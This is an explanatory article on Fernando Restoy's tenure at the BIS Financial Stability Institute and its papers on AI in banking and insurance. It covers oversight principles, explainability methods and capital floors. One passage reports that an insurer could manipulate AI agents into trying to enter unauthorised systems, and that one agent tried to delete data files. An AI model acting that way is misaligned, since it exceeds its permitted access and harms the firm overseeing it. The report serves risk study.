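# Fernando Restoy and the Financial Stability Institute's work on artificial intelligence in finance

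## What is the Financial Stability Institute, and what did Restoy change there?

Fernando Restoy is a Spanish economist and former central banker who became chair of the Financial Stability Institute (FSI) in January 2017. The FSI is part of the Bank for International Settlements (BIS) in Basel, Switzerland, and helps the public authorities that oversee banks, insurers and other financial firms. Under Restoy, the institute added policy research to its earlier work training officials. Some of that research concerns the artificial intelligence (AI) that banks and insurers use and that their overseers have begun to use. Restoy co-wrote a 2025 paper on how far financial firms should be able to explain their AI models. The institute's staff wrote most of its other papers on AI.

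The BIS is a bank whose main customers are central banks. It takes their deposits, helps them manage their reserves, hosts meetings of their governors and employs economists to do research for them. Its *Annual Report 2025/26* (2026) gives its mission as supporting central banks' pursuit of monetary and financial stability through international cooperation. The BIS had about 1,200 staff in March 2026. The FSI dates from 1998, according to its *About the FSI*, although *Financial Stability Institute Names New Chair*, from the trade publication WatersTechnology, dates its founding to 1999 and credits it jointly to the BIS and the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision.

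### Why the institute cannot bind anyone

A financial supervisor is a public authority that checks whether banks, insurers and other financial firms are sound and follow the rules. The European Central Bank (ECB) supervises the largest banks in the euro area, and the Prudential Regulation Authority supervises banks and insurers in the United Kingdom. Many of the rules they apply began as standards agreed by international committees called standard-setting bodies, such as the Basel Committee for banks and the International Association of Insurance Supervisors (IAIS) for insurers. National authorities then write these standards into their own rules.

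The FSI works at that last stage. Its mandate is to assist supervisors worldwide, which it does by helping them adopt sound supervisory practices and implement standards that others have agreed. It sets no standards of its own, inspects no banks and cannot overrule a national authority. A recommendation from its staff takes effect only if a standard-setting body or a national authority takes it up. Two staff members, Prenio and Yong (2021), compared early guidance on AI in finance in *Humans keeping AI in check*. They hoped that other authorities "may draw inspiration" from the comparison and saw scope for the standard-setting bodies to develop international guidance or standards.

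The institute has close contact with people who have a say over banking and insurance rules. In 2017 the BIS set up an advisory board for it, which typically meets once a year and comments on the institute's goals and draft programme. The members include Erik Thedéen, who chairs the Basel Committee; Toshiyuki Miyoshi, who chairs the executive committee of the IAIS; Claudia Buch, the ECB's head of banking supervision; Michelle Bowman, the vice chair for supervision at the US Federal Reserve; and Pan Gongsheng, the governor of the People's Bank of China. They see what the institute plans to work on, but membership does not commit them to its proposals.

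AI concerns supervisors partly because financial firms already depend on mathematical models, for example to decide who gets a loan or what an insurance policy should cost. Model risk management consists of the rules and routines a firm uses to develop, document, test, approve and monitor these models. Errors matter more when a model is used to calculate regulatory capital, the loss-absorbing funds that a bank or insurer must hold. Some firms calculate part of this requirement with their own models, so a model that understates the risk of losses can leave a firm with too little capital. Prenio and Yong listed the calculation of regulatory capital among the possible uses of AI, along with more familiar ones such as fraud detection and customer chatbots. Supervisors can also use AI and other innovative technology, such as big data, in their own work. Such technology is called suptech, short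 for supervisory technology.

### From training to policy work

The BIS chose Restoy in July 2016 to succeed Josef Tošovský, who had chaired the institute since 2000. BIS's *Fernando Restoy appointed as Chair of the Financial Stability Institute* (2016) announced a five-year term from 1 January 2017. Restoy would be responsible for developing the institute's strategic direction and for the quality of its services, and would take part in the general management of the BIS.

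Before joining the institute, Restoy worked at the kind of authority it serves. He joined the Bank of Spain in 1991, was at the CNMV, the Spanish securities regulator, from 2007 to 2012, mostly as vice-chair, and was then deputy governor of the Bank of Spain until he moved to Basel. His official BIS biography, *Fernando Restoy*, also records that he chaired the FROB, the Spanish authority that deals with failing banks, from 2012 to 2015, and sat on the ECB's supervisory board from 2014 to 2016. He had therefore seen international standards from the perspective of the authorities that must apply them. He trained in economics and econometrics, and none of these posts was specifically about technology.

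Restoy's original term was due to run until the end of 2021, but he stayed on. The BIS still listed him as chair in August 2026, and he gave the speech *The quest for a more efficient bank resolution regime* as chair in Paris on 1 September 2026.

Restoy looked back over eight years in the job in an interview with Central Banking, *Fernando Restoy on supervision, geopolitical risks and the rise of non-banks*. He said the institute he joined had "a different business model" and was "pretty much focused on training". A "major innovation", he said, was to start doing policy work, looking at practical policy issues across regulators around the world.

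This is Restoy's account of his own tenure, but the documents are consistent with it. When the BIS announced his appointment in 2016, it described an institute that spread global standards and best practices, helped central bankers and supervisors to discuss financial stability, and ran "an extensive programme of meetings, seminars and online tutorials". The description did not mention policy research. FSI Insights, the institute's series of papers on how authorities put policy into practice, had reached number 35 by August 2021 and number 71 by December 2025.

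Most of this research is comparative. For the 2021 paper on AI, Prenio and Yong collected policy documents from nine jurisdictions, as well as international and cross-industry guidance that also applied to finance. They interviewed officials at four authorities, including the Monetary Authority of Singapore and the UK Prudential Regulation Authority. They then sorted the documents by shared principles. A supervisor writing AI guidance for the first time can use such a paper to see what others have tried.

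The change matters a good deal for AI because the institute could start comparing unfinished national approaches before international standards for AI in finance existed. Most of the documents that Prenio and Yong found were discussion papers and statements of principle, so the institute would have had little to teach on the subject if it had only taught agreed standards. However, nobody had yet tested the practices it described for long.

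### How the work reaches supervisors

The Financial Stability Institute publishes in four main series. The figures for new titles come from *2025 in review*, its annual account of its activities.

| Series | Purpose | New titles in 2025 | A 2025 title on AI or technology |
|---|---|---|---|
| FSI Insights | Papers on practical regulatory and supervisory questions, often comparing authorities | 7 | *Smart supervision*, on training supervisors in technology |
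| FSI Briefs | Short technical notes on topical subjects | 5 | *Starting with the basics*, on supervisors' use of generative AI |
| FSI Occasional Papers | Papers on a range of topics of interest to authorities | 2 | *Managing explanations*, on AI explainability |
| FSI Executive Summaries | Brief synopses, mainly of new and revised global standards | 7 | *Financial stability implications of artificial intelligence* |

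The institute counts the first three series as its policy papers, and it published 14 of these in both 2024 and 2025. Only a small share of them deal with AI. Most of the 2025 papers dealt with older concerns of bank regulation, such as capital, liquidity and how to handle failing banks, and others covered stablecoins, reinsurance and households' financial health.

It is hard to say how many people read the Financial Stability Institute's publications. The institute counted 303,000 downloads in 2025, up from 217,000 in 2024. The BIS annual report lists only about 70,000 for the year to March 2026, made up of 16,358 for FSI Insights, 12,268 for the executive summaries and 41,147 for the institute's other policy publications. The two periods overlap by nine months, so timing is unlikely to explain the whole gap. The institute's total covers everything it has ever published, while the BIS may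 have counted only recent titles. Neither figure shows how many of the downloads were by supervisors or whether anyone used the papers.

The institute's executive summaries contain less of its own analysis than its policy papers do. *Financial stability implications of artificial intelligence* (2025) condenses a November 2024 report by the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the global financial system. According to the summary, financial firms use AI mostly to improve internal operations and comply with regulation, and are more cautious about using it to earn revenue. The risks to the wider system include reliance on a few suppliers of hardware and cloud services, the chance that firms with similar models and training data will move in the same direction at once, cyberattacks, and models that firms cannot explain. The Board recommends that authorities collect better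 data on how firms use AI, check whether their existing frameworks cover the risks, and build up their own skills.

The same material went into FSI Connect, an e-learning platform that the BIS opened in 2004 and reserves for central banks, supervisors, deposit insurers and other eligible public bodies. In 2025 it had 10,620 subscriptions from 288 authorities in 155 jurisdictions. Ten new sets of tutorials came out that year, including one on AI and financial stability. The institute has also started using AI to prepare teaching material, and plans to add a chatbot and AI-generated videos.

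The institute's longer courses reach fewer people. Nearly 2,000 staff of financial authorities took the five online courses it ran with partners in 2025. One, which lasted from early April to late June, covered financial innovation and technology. The others covered banking supervision, insurance supervision, the handling of failing banks, and climate and environmental risks.

The institute organised 34 events in 2025, with 2,937 participants. Eight were high-level meetings, which are for the heads of authorities and usually cover one region and one industry. Fifteen were policy implementation meetings, for senior officials one level down. The institute often holds events with other organisations. In December 2025, for instance, it held a high-level meeting with the Arab Monetary Fund and the Basel Committee, where Randall Kroszner, an external member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy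 Committee, gave the speech *Promoting Innovation While Guarding Against Financial Stability Risks* (2025). AI has since had a larger place in the programme. BIS's overview of the institute's work, *Financial Stability Institute*, lists a two-day meeting on AI and cyber resilience in Basel in September 2026. The institute also runs an Informal Suptech Network, through which supervisors share their experience with their own tools.

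The institute's most prominent platform is a session at the annual general meeting of the BIS. The session follows the regulatory debate of the year, which was cryptoassets in 2023 and the relation between financial regulation and competitiveness in 2025.

### What Restoy can take credit for

FSI Insights papers on AI and suptech carry the line "Authorised by the Chair of the FSI, Fernando Restoy". In the 2021 paper, it appears on the opening page, directly below a statement that the views in the series are "solely those of the authors" and may differ from those of the BIS and the committees that meet in Basel. Restoy approved the publication of these papers and is responsible for that decision, but his authorisation doesn't show that he wrote any part of them or agrees with every conclusion. He is not among the six people Prenio and Yong thanked for comments in the 2021 paper.

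Jermy Prenio and Jeffery Yong both worked on *Smart supervision*, with Juan Carlos Crisanto and Johannes Ehrentraud, and on the explainability paper, with Restoy and Fernando Pérez-Cruz. Prenio was also the sole author of the 2025 brief on supervisors' use of generative AI. Crisanto is the institute's deputy chair. In its speaker profile *Juan Carlos Crisanto*, ASIFMA, an Asian securities industry association, lists his primary focus as overseeing the institute's policy and outreach work on technology, along with its training. Crisanto therefore probably does at least as much as Restoy to direct the AI work day to day.

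Restoy himself has mostly written and spoken about banks. He was a named author of four of the institute's 14 policy papers in 2025. Three of them concerned liquidity requirements, capital requirements and the measures supervisors take when they see weaknesses in how a bank is run. Most of the 11 speeches the institute lists for him that year were about European banking regulation and the handling of failing banks, and none has AI in its title. Other staff spoke at outside events on AI, including a workshop in France on how to supervise it and a conference in Senegal on what it means for central banks.

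As chair, Restoy can take credit for the institute's turn to policy research, which allowed Prenio, Yong and their colleagues to write about AI. The firmest evidence of his own views on AI is *Managing explanations*, the September 2025 paper on explainability, which he wrote with three co-authors. The byline doesn't show which of its ideas came from him.

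## What did the institute say banks and insurers should do when they use AI?

The institute's advice to banks and insurers comes mainly from two staff papers, the 2021 comparison by Prenio and Yong and a longer update from December 2024. In both, the staff argued that firms should govern an AI model much as they govern any other model they depend on. The board remains responsible, specialists test the model before and after the firm starts using it, and the checks become stricter as the possible harm grows. AI mostly adds duties towards customers, who may face decisions that nobody can explain to them or that treat them unfairly.

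### Five principles and one gap

Prenio and Yong interviewed the EU's banking and insurance authorities as well as the authorities in Singapore and the UK. They found that five principles recurred in the policy documents: reliability, accountability, transparency, fairness and ethics. Authorities name and group these ideas differently, so the five labels reflect Prenio and Yong's own judgement. For each principle, they compared the new guidance on AI with what supervisors already required of traditional (non-AI) models.

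| Principle | What existing rules already covered | What guidance on AI added |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability | Independent testing, checks on data, regular review | Attention to the harm that inaccurate or biased results could do to customers |
| Accountability | Ultimate responsibility of the board and senior management | Human involvement as a necessity, and ways for customers to challenge decisions |
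| Transparency | Documentation and explanations for managers, auditors and supervisors | Telling customers that AI affected a decision, which data it used and what follows for them |
| Fairness | A duty on insurers to treat customers fairly, with no direct equivalent in international banking standards | Preventing bias that leads to discrimination |
| Ethics | Codes of conduct and the board's responsibility for honesty and integrity | Explicit attention to whether a model exploits or harms customers, for example by using illegally obtained information |

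Even where existing rules cover a subject, they may need adjusting. A firm that significantly changes a model it uses for regulatory capital typically needs its supervisor to approve the model again. Some machine-learning models adjust themselves as they receive new data, so firms would need constant approvals if every adjustment counted as a significant change. Prenio and Yong thought re-approval made sense only when the model's performance or outputs changed significantly.

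The duties towards customers also have precedents. Under Singapore's 2018 principles, firms should let people ask about an AI decision, appeal against it and provide more data for the review. Americans already had the right to see their credit reports and have mistakes corrected.

Prenio and Yong found that the main gap in international banking standards was fairness. The standards focus on the soundness of banks and address discrimination only indirectly, for instance by requiring checks that the data behind a credit rating are appropriate. Consumer law fills part of the gap by prohibiting discrimination in the EU, South Africa and the United States, but in some other jurisdictions it contains no explicit ban.

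A credit model can discriminate without anyone intending it to. If a bank granted few loans to some group in the past, a model that learns from the bank's records may give its members low scores for that reason alone. Somebody must decide what counts as fair before anyone can judge whether such a result is acceptable, even at a bank with good documentation and an attentive board. Researchers have proposed more than 20 mathematical definitions of fairness. Some differences in treatment may be worth keeping, such as cheaper car insurance for people whose tracked driving is careful.

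Some authorities let each firm set its own fairness objective. Prenio and Yong accepted this approach but warned that a firm's definition could fall short of what consumers expect. They suggested that jurisdictions make non-discrimination an explicit aim of consumer protection law. This would give financial authorities a legal basis for guidance on AI and hold decisions by people, traditional models and AI to the same standard. It would not settle which definition of fairness to use.

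### Keeping a person responsible

Much of the guidance relies on people to catch unfair results. A human in the loop can intervene in individual decisions made with an AI system, for example by reviewing a loan refusal before the bank sends it. A human on the loop helps design the system and later reviews its performance. Rules for traditional models also allow human judgement, but with more caution. A bank that overrides its own credit model must record the override and separately track how well its overrides perform.

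The argument for human involvement is more about responsibility than accuracy. Prenio and Yong conceded that people also make biased and mistaken decisions, but in their view a supervisor can hold a person unambiguously accountable. This is simplest at the top of a firm, where the board and senior management answer for everything the firm does, and harder lower down. They left open whether the developer, the head of the credit department or the chief executive should answer for an algorithm that systematically refuses loans to black applicants in a certain postcode.

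Prenio and Yong also admitted that a human reviewer may not be much of a check. The French supervisor, the ACPR, had warned that someone who overrules a correct result could be liable for the error, which gives reviewers a reason to agree with the model. They may also agree because they would otherwise have to justify a different view. Reviewers who disagree may bring their own bias, and the firm then has to explain their subjective judgements as well as the model's output. Prenio and Yong saw "some irony" in relying on humans to prevent unfair results that reflect human flaws.

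Later research supports their doubts. In a 2024 article in *Nature Human Behaviour*, Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone combined the results of 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two working alone, and the losses were concentrated in decision-making tasks. Working together tended to help when the person was better than the AI and to hurt when the AI was better. The experiments were not specifically about finance, but a bank cannot assume that adding a reviewer will make its decisions more accurate. A reviewer can still be useful in other ways, such as hearing appeals.

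### Matching scrutiny to the use

Human review also reduces the savings that lead firms to automate. Prenio and Yong therefore proposed that supervisors base their requirements on how a firm uses AI. General rules on governance, risk management and data privacy would apply to every AI model. Further requirements would depend on whether the model deals with customers, how much it affects them and whether the firm needs a supervisor's approval to use it.

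A customer support chatbot deals with customers but normally has little effect on them. The firm would have to meet requirements on fairness, ethics and data privacy, in addition to the general rules. Conduct supervisors, who oversee how firms treat their customers, would cover the chatbot in their ordinary work.

A model that assesses creditworthiness can lead a firm to deny someone a loan, so the firm would face stricter requirements on all five principles, including duties to inform applicants and be accountable to them. Conduct supervisors would examine the model more closely and include it in industry-wide reviews.

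An internal administrative tool, such as one that summarises meeting minutes, would need only the general treatment. Customers don't see a model that calculates regulatory capital either, but errors in it matter more. The firm would need approval to use it and would face stricter requirements on reliability, accountability and transparency. It would have to explain the model to prudential supervisors, who oversee firms' financial soundness, but not to customers.

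This scheme lets supervisors focus on the models that can do the most damage. It works less well when a tool does more than its label suggests. By 2024 the Singaporean bank DBS had a chatbot that could process a loan application and immediately transfer the money to a successful applicant, so it was closer to the creditworthiness model than to customer support.

Internal tools that can act on other systems may be more dangerous than the 2021 scheme implies. DIGIT's *12 Steps to Safer AI Adoption in Financial Services* (2026) reports that a large life insurer tested AI agents, which carry out tasks with some independence, and found that it could manipulate them into trying to enter systems they were not authorized to use. One agent tried to delete data files. Under the scheme, an internal agent of this kind would receive only the general treatment unless its use required a supervisor's approval.

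### What generative AI changed

Crisanto, Leuterio and colleagues (2024) updated the comparison three years later in *Regulating AI in the financial sector*. They examined newer guidance, particularly from Brazil, China, the EU, Qatar, Singapore, the UK and the United States, and spoke to firms and authorities. They concentrated on underwriting, in which a lender or insurer decides whether to accept an applicant and at what price, to see how general principles would work in practice. The EU's AI Act treats several uses of AI in underwriting as high-risk, including credit scoring and the pricing of life and health insurance for individuals.

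Generative AI, which produces new text, images or other content, became widely available between the two papers. Crisanto and colleagues concluded that it mainly increased risks that firms already knew about. Generative models can invent information and give different answers to the same question, which makes them harder to test. People may also overestimate a system that converses like a human.

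The technology also makes firms more dependent on outside suppliers, because few companies can afford to train the large models it relies on. Google, OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft owned 97 of the 163 released between 2019 and 2023. Newer guidance emphasized data privacy and security more than the 2021 documents did, and some of it also covered intellectual property and energy use.

At the end of 2024, banks and insurers were using generative AI mostly to make their staff more productive, and rarely let it deal with customers or make high-risk decisions. In the consultation version of *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), the Financial Stability Board found that the use of AI in finance appeared to have accelerated since 2024. Banks were still more cautious about using it for core financial decisions.

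### Why few authorities wrote separate AI rules

Of the authorities that Crisanto and colleagues examined, only Qatar's central bank and several US state insurance regulators had issued regulations specifically on financial firms' use of AI. Others had published general principles or explained how their existing rules applied. Crisanto and colleagues thought this was mainly because rules on governance, risk management and consumer protection already dealt with the same themes. Supervisors also generally try to set the same requirements whatever technology a firm uses.

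Separate rules for AI would need a definition of it, and a broad definition can cover ordinary statistical models that firms have used for decades. Without such rules, firms may hesitate to spend billions on AI that a later regulation could restrict. Crisanto and colleagues recognised this drawback but still thought it more practical for authorities to pursue the same outcomes whatever technology firms use.

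They saw a possible need for more guidance in six areas:

- who is responsible at each stage of an AI system's life, and when a person should intervene;
- what expertise boards and staff need;
- model risk management, including how firms choose techniques for explaining their models;
- the quality, privacy and security of data;
- new types of lender and insurer, and partnerships in which a technology company deals with the customer while a bank makes the credit decision;
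- outside suppliers of AI.

Some of this would mean extending existing rules. For example, some authorities apply model risk management requirements only to models that firms use for regulatory purposes, and Crisanto and colleagues suggested that these authorities consider covering all models.

AI models from outside suppliers present a harder problem. In a 2023 survey of 1,240 respondents from organisations in many industries, 78% used third-party AI models and 53% used only those. A bank can monitor how well a purchased model predicts defaults among its own borrowers, but it may be unable to tell a rejected applicant what drove the decision because the supplier keeps the model's details confidential. The bank is still accountable for the refusal.

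Technology companies have proposed dividing responsibility according to what each party controls. The supplier would document the underlying model, and the bank would answer for how it adapts and uses that model. Crisanto and colleagues were not sure this would give customers an adequate explanation. They reasoned that if suppliers had to explain their part to customers, financial authorities would have to oversee the suppliers too.

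### Who took up the ideas

Two months after the institute published the 2021 paper, Yong discussed it before the artificial intelligence task force of the US House Financial Services Committee. In the testimony, *Beyond I, Robot*, Yong (2021) named the paper as the basis and said it covered 19 documents from 16 national or regional authorities and two international organisations. Yong also repeated the five principles, the gap in fairness and the case for tailoring scrutiny to the use. Yong spoke voluntarily and in a personal capacity, and the testimony shows only that legislators heard the ideas.

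The IAIS, the international body for insurance supervisors, took positions on AI that fit the institute's approach. It published its paper on the supervision of AI in July 2025, after consulting on a draft. In the draft, it asked supervisors to make sure that insurers could meaningfully explain the outcomes of their AI systems, and it stressed that insurers should regularly assess their reliance on AI suppliers. It had also concluded that its existing standards were broad enough to cover the risks of AI. Crisanto and colleagues cited the draft in their own paper, so in this case the institute was borrowing from a standard-setting body. The IAIS and the institute also started from the same insurance standards, so they could have agreed without the institute influencing the IAIS.

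The Financial Stability Board consulted on its report from 10 June 2026 and published the final version on 15 October, with additions on AI agents, documentation, transparency and outside suppliers, as DIGIT reported. The report contains 12 voluntary practices, four on governance across the whole firm and eight on managing AI systems from selection to daily use. The Board says that the practices are not an international standard. Prenio and Yong saw scope for international guidance or standards in 2021, and the Board's report provides such guidance.

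In the consultation version, the Financial Stability Board cited a 2025 publication by the institute, rather than the 2021 or 2024 paper, as one of five sources for a passage on the benefits of AI. The citation does not concern how firms should govern AI, but on that subject the Board agrees with the institute that boards of directors should take responsibility, people should oversee AI systems, and safeguards should match the importance of the use.

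Such agreement is weak evidence of influence because authorities often borrow from one another. The Board advises firms to prefer more explainable models where feasible and to add other controls otherwise. Prenio and Yong described similar advice in 2021, but they took it from the EU insurance authority. They thought the most work remained on fairness, yet none of the Board's 12 practices is specifically about it, perhaps because the Board's main concern is financial stability.

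### When many firms act alike

Nearly all of this advice concerns what happens inside a single firm. Some economists who study financial stability, among them Jón Daníelsson and, separately, Stephen Cecchetti and co-authors, object that governing models firm by firm misses risks that arise from firms' combined behaviour. If ten banks each use a carefully tested model to manage their investments, and the models have learned from similar data, they may all recommend selling the same assets on the same day. Each sale may be prudent for the bank making it, but together the sales could cause prices to collapse. A supervisor who checked each bank's testing and documentation might find nothing wrong.

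Prenio and Yong gave this problem little attention. They noted that reliance on a few suppliers remained a concern and that a cyberattack on a model could become systemic, but their scheme classifies each model by its effects on a single firm and its customers. A model that seems harmless in one firm could therefore escape close scrutiny even if hundreds of firms relied on it.

Crisanto and colleagues listed such herding among the risks of AI because it could amplify market swings. They also warned that a failure at a shared supplier could disrupt many firms at once. Each firm can manage its own contract but not the effect of an outage on other firms, so they saw a growing case for financial authorities to oversee important suppliers directly.

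They offered no comparable remedy for herding and raised it again only as a topic for further research on AI that firms use to comply with regulation. For instance, if many banks bought similar models from the same vendor to calculate regulatory capital, one error could weaken all of them.

Supervisors still have good reason to check individual models, since a bad model can harm a firm's customers whatever other firms do. To detect herding, however, they also need information that no single firm has, such as how many firms use the same model or train on the same data. The industry-wide reviews that Prenio and Yong proposed for high-impact models could provide some of it, if supervisors also looked for similarities between firms. The Financial Stability Board also addressed its 2026 practices to individual firms, reasoning that responsible adoption reduces risks to the system. This is plausible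 for risks from a firm's own mistakes, but responsible adoption does less to reduce the risk from many banks using the same model.

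## What does Restoy propose for AI models that cannot be fully explained?

The two staff papers left open whether supervisors should let a bank use an AI model that predicts better than any alternative but whose outputs nobody can fully explain. In September 2025, Restoy and three co-authors suggested that supervisors could allow such a model if it clearly outperforms simpler ones, falls only slightly short of the standard for explanation and comes with other safeguards. They suggested tighter limits for models that calculate regulatory capital.

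Two of Restoy's earlier statements on technology contain little about AI. In a policy note based on an October 2019 talk, Restoy used the institute's "fintech tree", a diagram with new financial services at the top, the technologies that enable them in the trunk and supportive public policies at the roots. AI is in the trunk, alongside cloud computing and biometrics. Restoy also noted that some authorities, such as those in Luxembourg and Singapore, were acting against the misuse of AI in lending and insurance. *Technology and climate*, a speech Restoy gave in March 2023, discusses technological disruption without mentioning AI.

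### Explaining a model and understanding it

Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues (2025), in *Managing explanations*, distinguished two terms that many people use interchangeably. Explainability is how well someone can explain the reasons for a model's output to a human, such as why it recommended refusing a loan. Interpretability is how well a human can understand the model's inner workings, and so how it arrived at that recommendation. The US standards agency NIST defines the two words almost the other way round.

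A small decision tree is interpretable because anyone can follow its steps. For example, it might refuse applicants whose debts exceed half their income and who have missed a payment in the past year. A deep neural network passes the same data through many layers, where thousands of parameters or more interact in non-linear ways. Nobody can reduce its output to a readable rule, but an analyst can study how the output changes with the inputs and offer reasons for it. Every interpretable model is explainable, but some explainable models, like this one, are not interpretable. Explainability is a matter of degree, so a supervisor may conclude that a model is explainable "to a certain extent".

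### Why existing rules are hard to meet

Pérez-Cruz and colleagues reviewed model risk management guidelines from Canada, Japan, the United Arab Emirates, the UK and the United States. Few mentioned explainability, but many of their requirements could not be met properly if no one could explain how a model worked. Directors had to understand models well enough to challenge them. Developers had to document a model's theory, assumptions and logic, and independent specialists had to judge whether the design was sound.

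Firms also have to rate each model's risk. Complexity raises the rating, and a higher rating brings more frequent and intensive checks. A neural network that decides who gets a loan would therefore face the strictest demands for explanation partly because it is hard to explain, which Restoy and his co-authors found somewhat ironic. Closer scrutiny of such a model makes sense, but the firm may be unable to meet these demands however hard it tries.

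Outside suppliers add to the difficulty. In a 2024 survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, half of the respondents said they only partly understood the AI they used because it came from third parties. The US and Japanese guidelines let firms adapt their testing when a supplier withheld information, while those of the central bank of the United Arab Emirates ruled out any third-party model that the firm did not fully understand.

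### Three ways to explain a black box

A firm can get a post hoc explanation by applying a separate technique to a model after it has produced an output. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues described three such techniques.

SHAP, short for Shapley additive explanations, divides a prediction among the inputs. Suppose a model estimates an applicant's risk of default at 10% with no information, 16% with only the applicant's income, 20% with only the applicant's debt and 30% with both. SHAP divides the increase of 20 percentage points, from 10% to 30%, between income and debt. How much each input adds depends on which comes first, so SHAP averages its contribution over both orders.

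| Order | Points added by income | Points added by debt |
|---|---|---|
| Income first | 6 (from 10% to 16%) | 14 (from 16% to 30%) |
| Debt first | 10 (from 20% to 30%) | 10 (from 10% to 20%) |
| Average | 8 | 12 |

Income therefore accounts for 8 points and debt for 12. Ten inputs can be ordered in more than 3.6 million ways, so software usually estimates the averages.

LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) approximates the black-box model near a single case. It creates many slightly altered versions of an application, runs the black-box model on each and fits a simple model to the results, giving more weight to the versions closest to the original. The simple model shows which inputs mattered most for this applicant, but it may be wrong about applicants who are very different from this one.

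A counterfactual explanation identifies the smallest change that would have led to a different result. For example, a bank could tell an applicant who earns £30,000 that it would have approved the loan if they earned £45,000. Customers can use this more easily than a list of percentages, but it does not show a supervisor how the model treats borrowers in general, so firms may need several techniques for different audiences.

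### When explanations mislead

Pérez-Cruz and colleagues listed five limitations of these techniques:

- an explanation may not reflect how the model actually made its decision;
- a small change in the data can produce a very different explanation;
- an explanation may not hold for a wider population;
- there is no accepted measure of whether an explanation is correct or complete;
- a misleading explanation can look plausible.

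A later experiment shows how serious the first problem can be. Cickovic and Serafino (2026), in *Explainability in machine learning*, generated artificial datasets with 50,000 records and 50 inputs, so they knew how much each input mattered. They trained four kinds of model and used SHAP, LIME and two other techniques to rank the inputs, repeating this 500 times. The rankings matched the true order almost perfectly when the inputs were unrelated, but when the inputs were correlated, typically at only about 0.2, median agreement usually fell to between 0.3 and 0.8, where 1 is a perfect match. Some of the three most important inputs dropped out of the top ten.

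Correlated inputs are normal in lending, where a larger loan usually means larger monthly repayments. But the experiment compared the explanations with the process that generated the data, not with what each model had learned, so some of the errors may lie in the models, which could have used one input as a stand-in for another. Either way, a bank that used the ranking to judge what drives defaults would be misled.

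The UK's Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) discussed AI with risk officers from 21 firms in October 2025. In its slides for the meetings, *Model Risk Management AI and ML Roundtable* (2025), it drew on this research and told firms that the techniques were likely to mislead them about how their models behaved.

Pérez-Cruz and colleagues warned that when a large language model describes its own reasoning, the description may sound convincing without reflecting how the model reached its answer. A model's answers also vary because it chooses each word partly at random. Researchers at Anthropic have traced only some of the intermediate steps inside one of the company's models. Firms may never learn how a supplier trained its model or on what data. Restoy and his co-authors thought the difficulty of explaining language models might confine them to low-risk activities.

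### The proposal for ordinary models

The proposal starts with explainability standards that depend on how a model is used, not only on its complexity. For critical decisions, supervisors could require models that are explainable by design, or at least sufficiently informative explanations of black boxes. Global Relay's *BIS Report says regulatory action on AI model explainability is imperative* reproduces the paper's illustration as a table. In it, a complex tool for summarising documents needs little explanation, while even a simple model for financial forecasting needs a lot. Credit and insurance underwriting involves a complex model and also needs a lot of explanation.

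A developer who chose a complex model over a simpler one would have to justify the choice, for instance by comparing the two models' performance on substantially different data. Supervisors could also grant a firm a waiver to use a model that misses the explainability standard if the model performs "unambiguously and significantly better" than simpler ones. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues would limit waivers to models that miss the standard by a small margin, and would consider how risky the use is.

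A firm using such a model would need to compensate with other safeguards. It could repeatedly test whether the model gives consistent results, with outsiders running some of the tests, and continuously monitor its outputs. People would oversee the model, and automatic "circuit breakers" would halt it in extreme or unexpected situations. Where errors could seriously harm customers or the firm itself, the firm would have to be ready to stop using the model as soon as it found a relevant flaw.

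### A stricter floor for capital models

Models that calculate regulatory capital are harder to accommodate, because a bank benefits when its own model finds little risk. When the Basel Committee proposed in 2001 to let banks base the capital for their loans on internal ratings of borrowers, it stressed that a black box that bank staff did not understand well would not inspire confidence. At least one bank, Intesa Sanpaolo, has nevertheless used machine learning to calculate capital for credit risk. The rules require results to be plausible and intuitive, but Dutch authorities have pointed out that a counterintuitive estimate from AI can turn out to be more accurate than a traditional one.

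Pérez-Cruz and colleagues worried that a ban would discourage banks from developing better models for managing risk. As a compromise, supervisors could allow complex AI models only for certain types of risk and certain exposures. Alternatively, supervisors could apply a stricter output floor, which limits how far a bank's own models may reduce its capital requirement below the standard calculation.

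The Basel Committee's *Calculation of minimum risk-based capital requirements* requires a bank to have total capital of at least 8% of its risk-weighted assets, before additional buffers. Risk-weighted assets are the bank's loans and other exposures, adjusted for risk. The bank may calculate them partly with its own approved models, but the total must be at least 72.5% of the figure from the standard methods. The Committee's *Transitional arrangements* phases in this floor, which is 65% in 2026 and rises to 70% in January 2027 and 72.5% in January 2028.

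In an invented example, a bank has €100 billion of risk-weighted assets under the standard methods and €60 billion under its AI models. The 85% floor below is also invented.

| Rule | Risk-weighted assets the bank must use | Minimum capital at 8% |
|---|---|---|
| AI models with no floor | €60 billion | €4.8 billion |
| Basel floor for 2026 (65%) | €65 billion | €5.2 billion |
| Full Basel floor (72.5%) | €72.5 billion | €5.8 billion |
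| Stricter floor (85%) | €85 billion | €6.8 billion |
| Standard methods only | €100 billion | €8 billion |

The stricter floor would reduce the bank's maximum saving from €2.2 billion to €1.2 billion. The bank would still have some reason to develop the model, and an error in it could do less damage. But a floor penalises accurate models along with faulty ones, because it applies whether or not a low estimate is wrong. It also offers little protection if the standard methods underestimate the same risk.

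Restoy and his co-authors gave no figure for the stricter floor. They also did not explain how it would work alongside the Basel floor, which applies to a bank's total risk-weighted assets rather than to the results of a particular kind of model.

Support for the existing floor has since weakened. Wilkes (2026), in *Europe's next chore*, reported that the United States had rejected it, leaving the EU with difficult decisions about its own version. Wilkes (2026), in *French regulator wants permanent changes to EU's output floor*, reported that by October the French supervisor wanted to change the floor permanently, but its Finnish and Dutch counterparts resisted. Alexander (2026), in *Senior French bank regulator calls for output floor reforms*, reported the French argument that fixes to credit risk models had already dealt with excessive variation in banks' results. Those fixes would offer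 less reassurance if banks adopted new kinds of model that were harder to check.

### Are the opaque models really better?

Waivers are useful only if opaque models outperform interpretable ones, which they often do not. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues acknowledged this view in a footnote, citing a 2023 report by Canada's bank supervisor and the Global Risk Institute. Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist, argued in 2019 that simple and complex models often perform about equally well on structured data with meaningful variables, which includes much of the data in a loan application. In 2023 François Candelon, Theodoros Evgeniou and David Martens compared the two kinds of model on nearly 100 datasets and found similar accuracy in almost 70% of them. The PRA told firms that traditional techniques may be better where AI brings only small gains.

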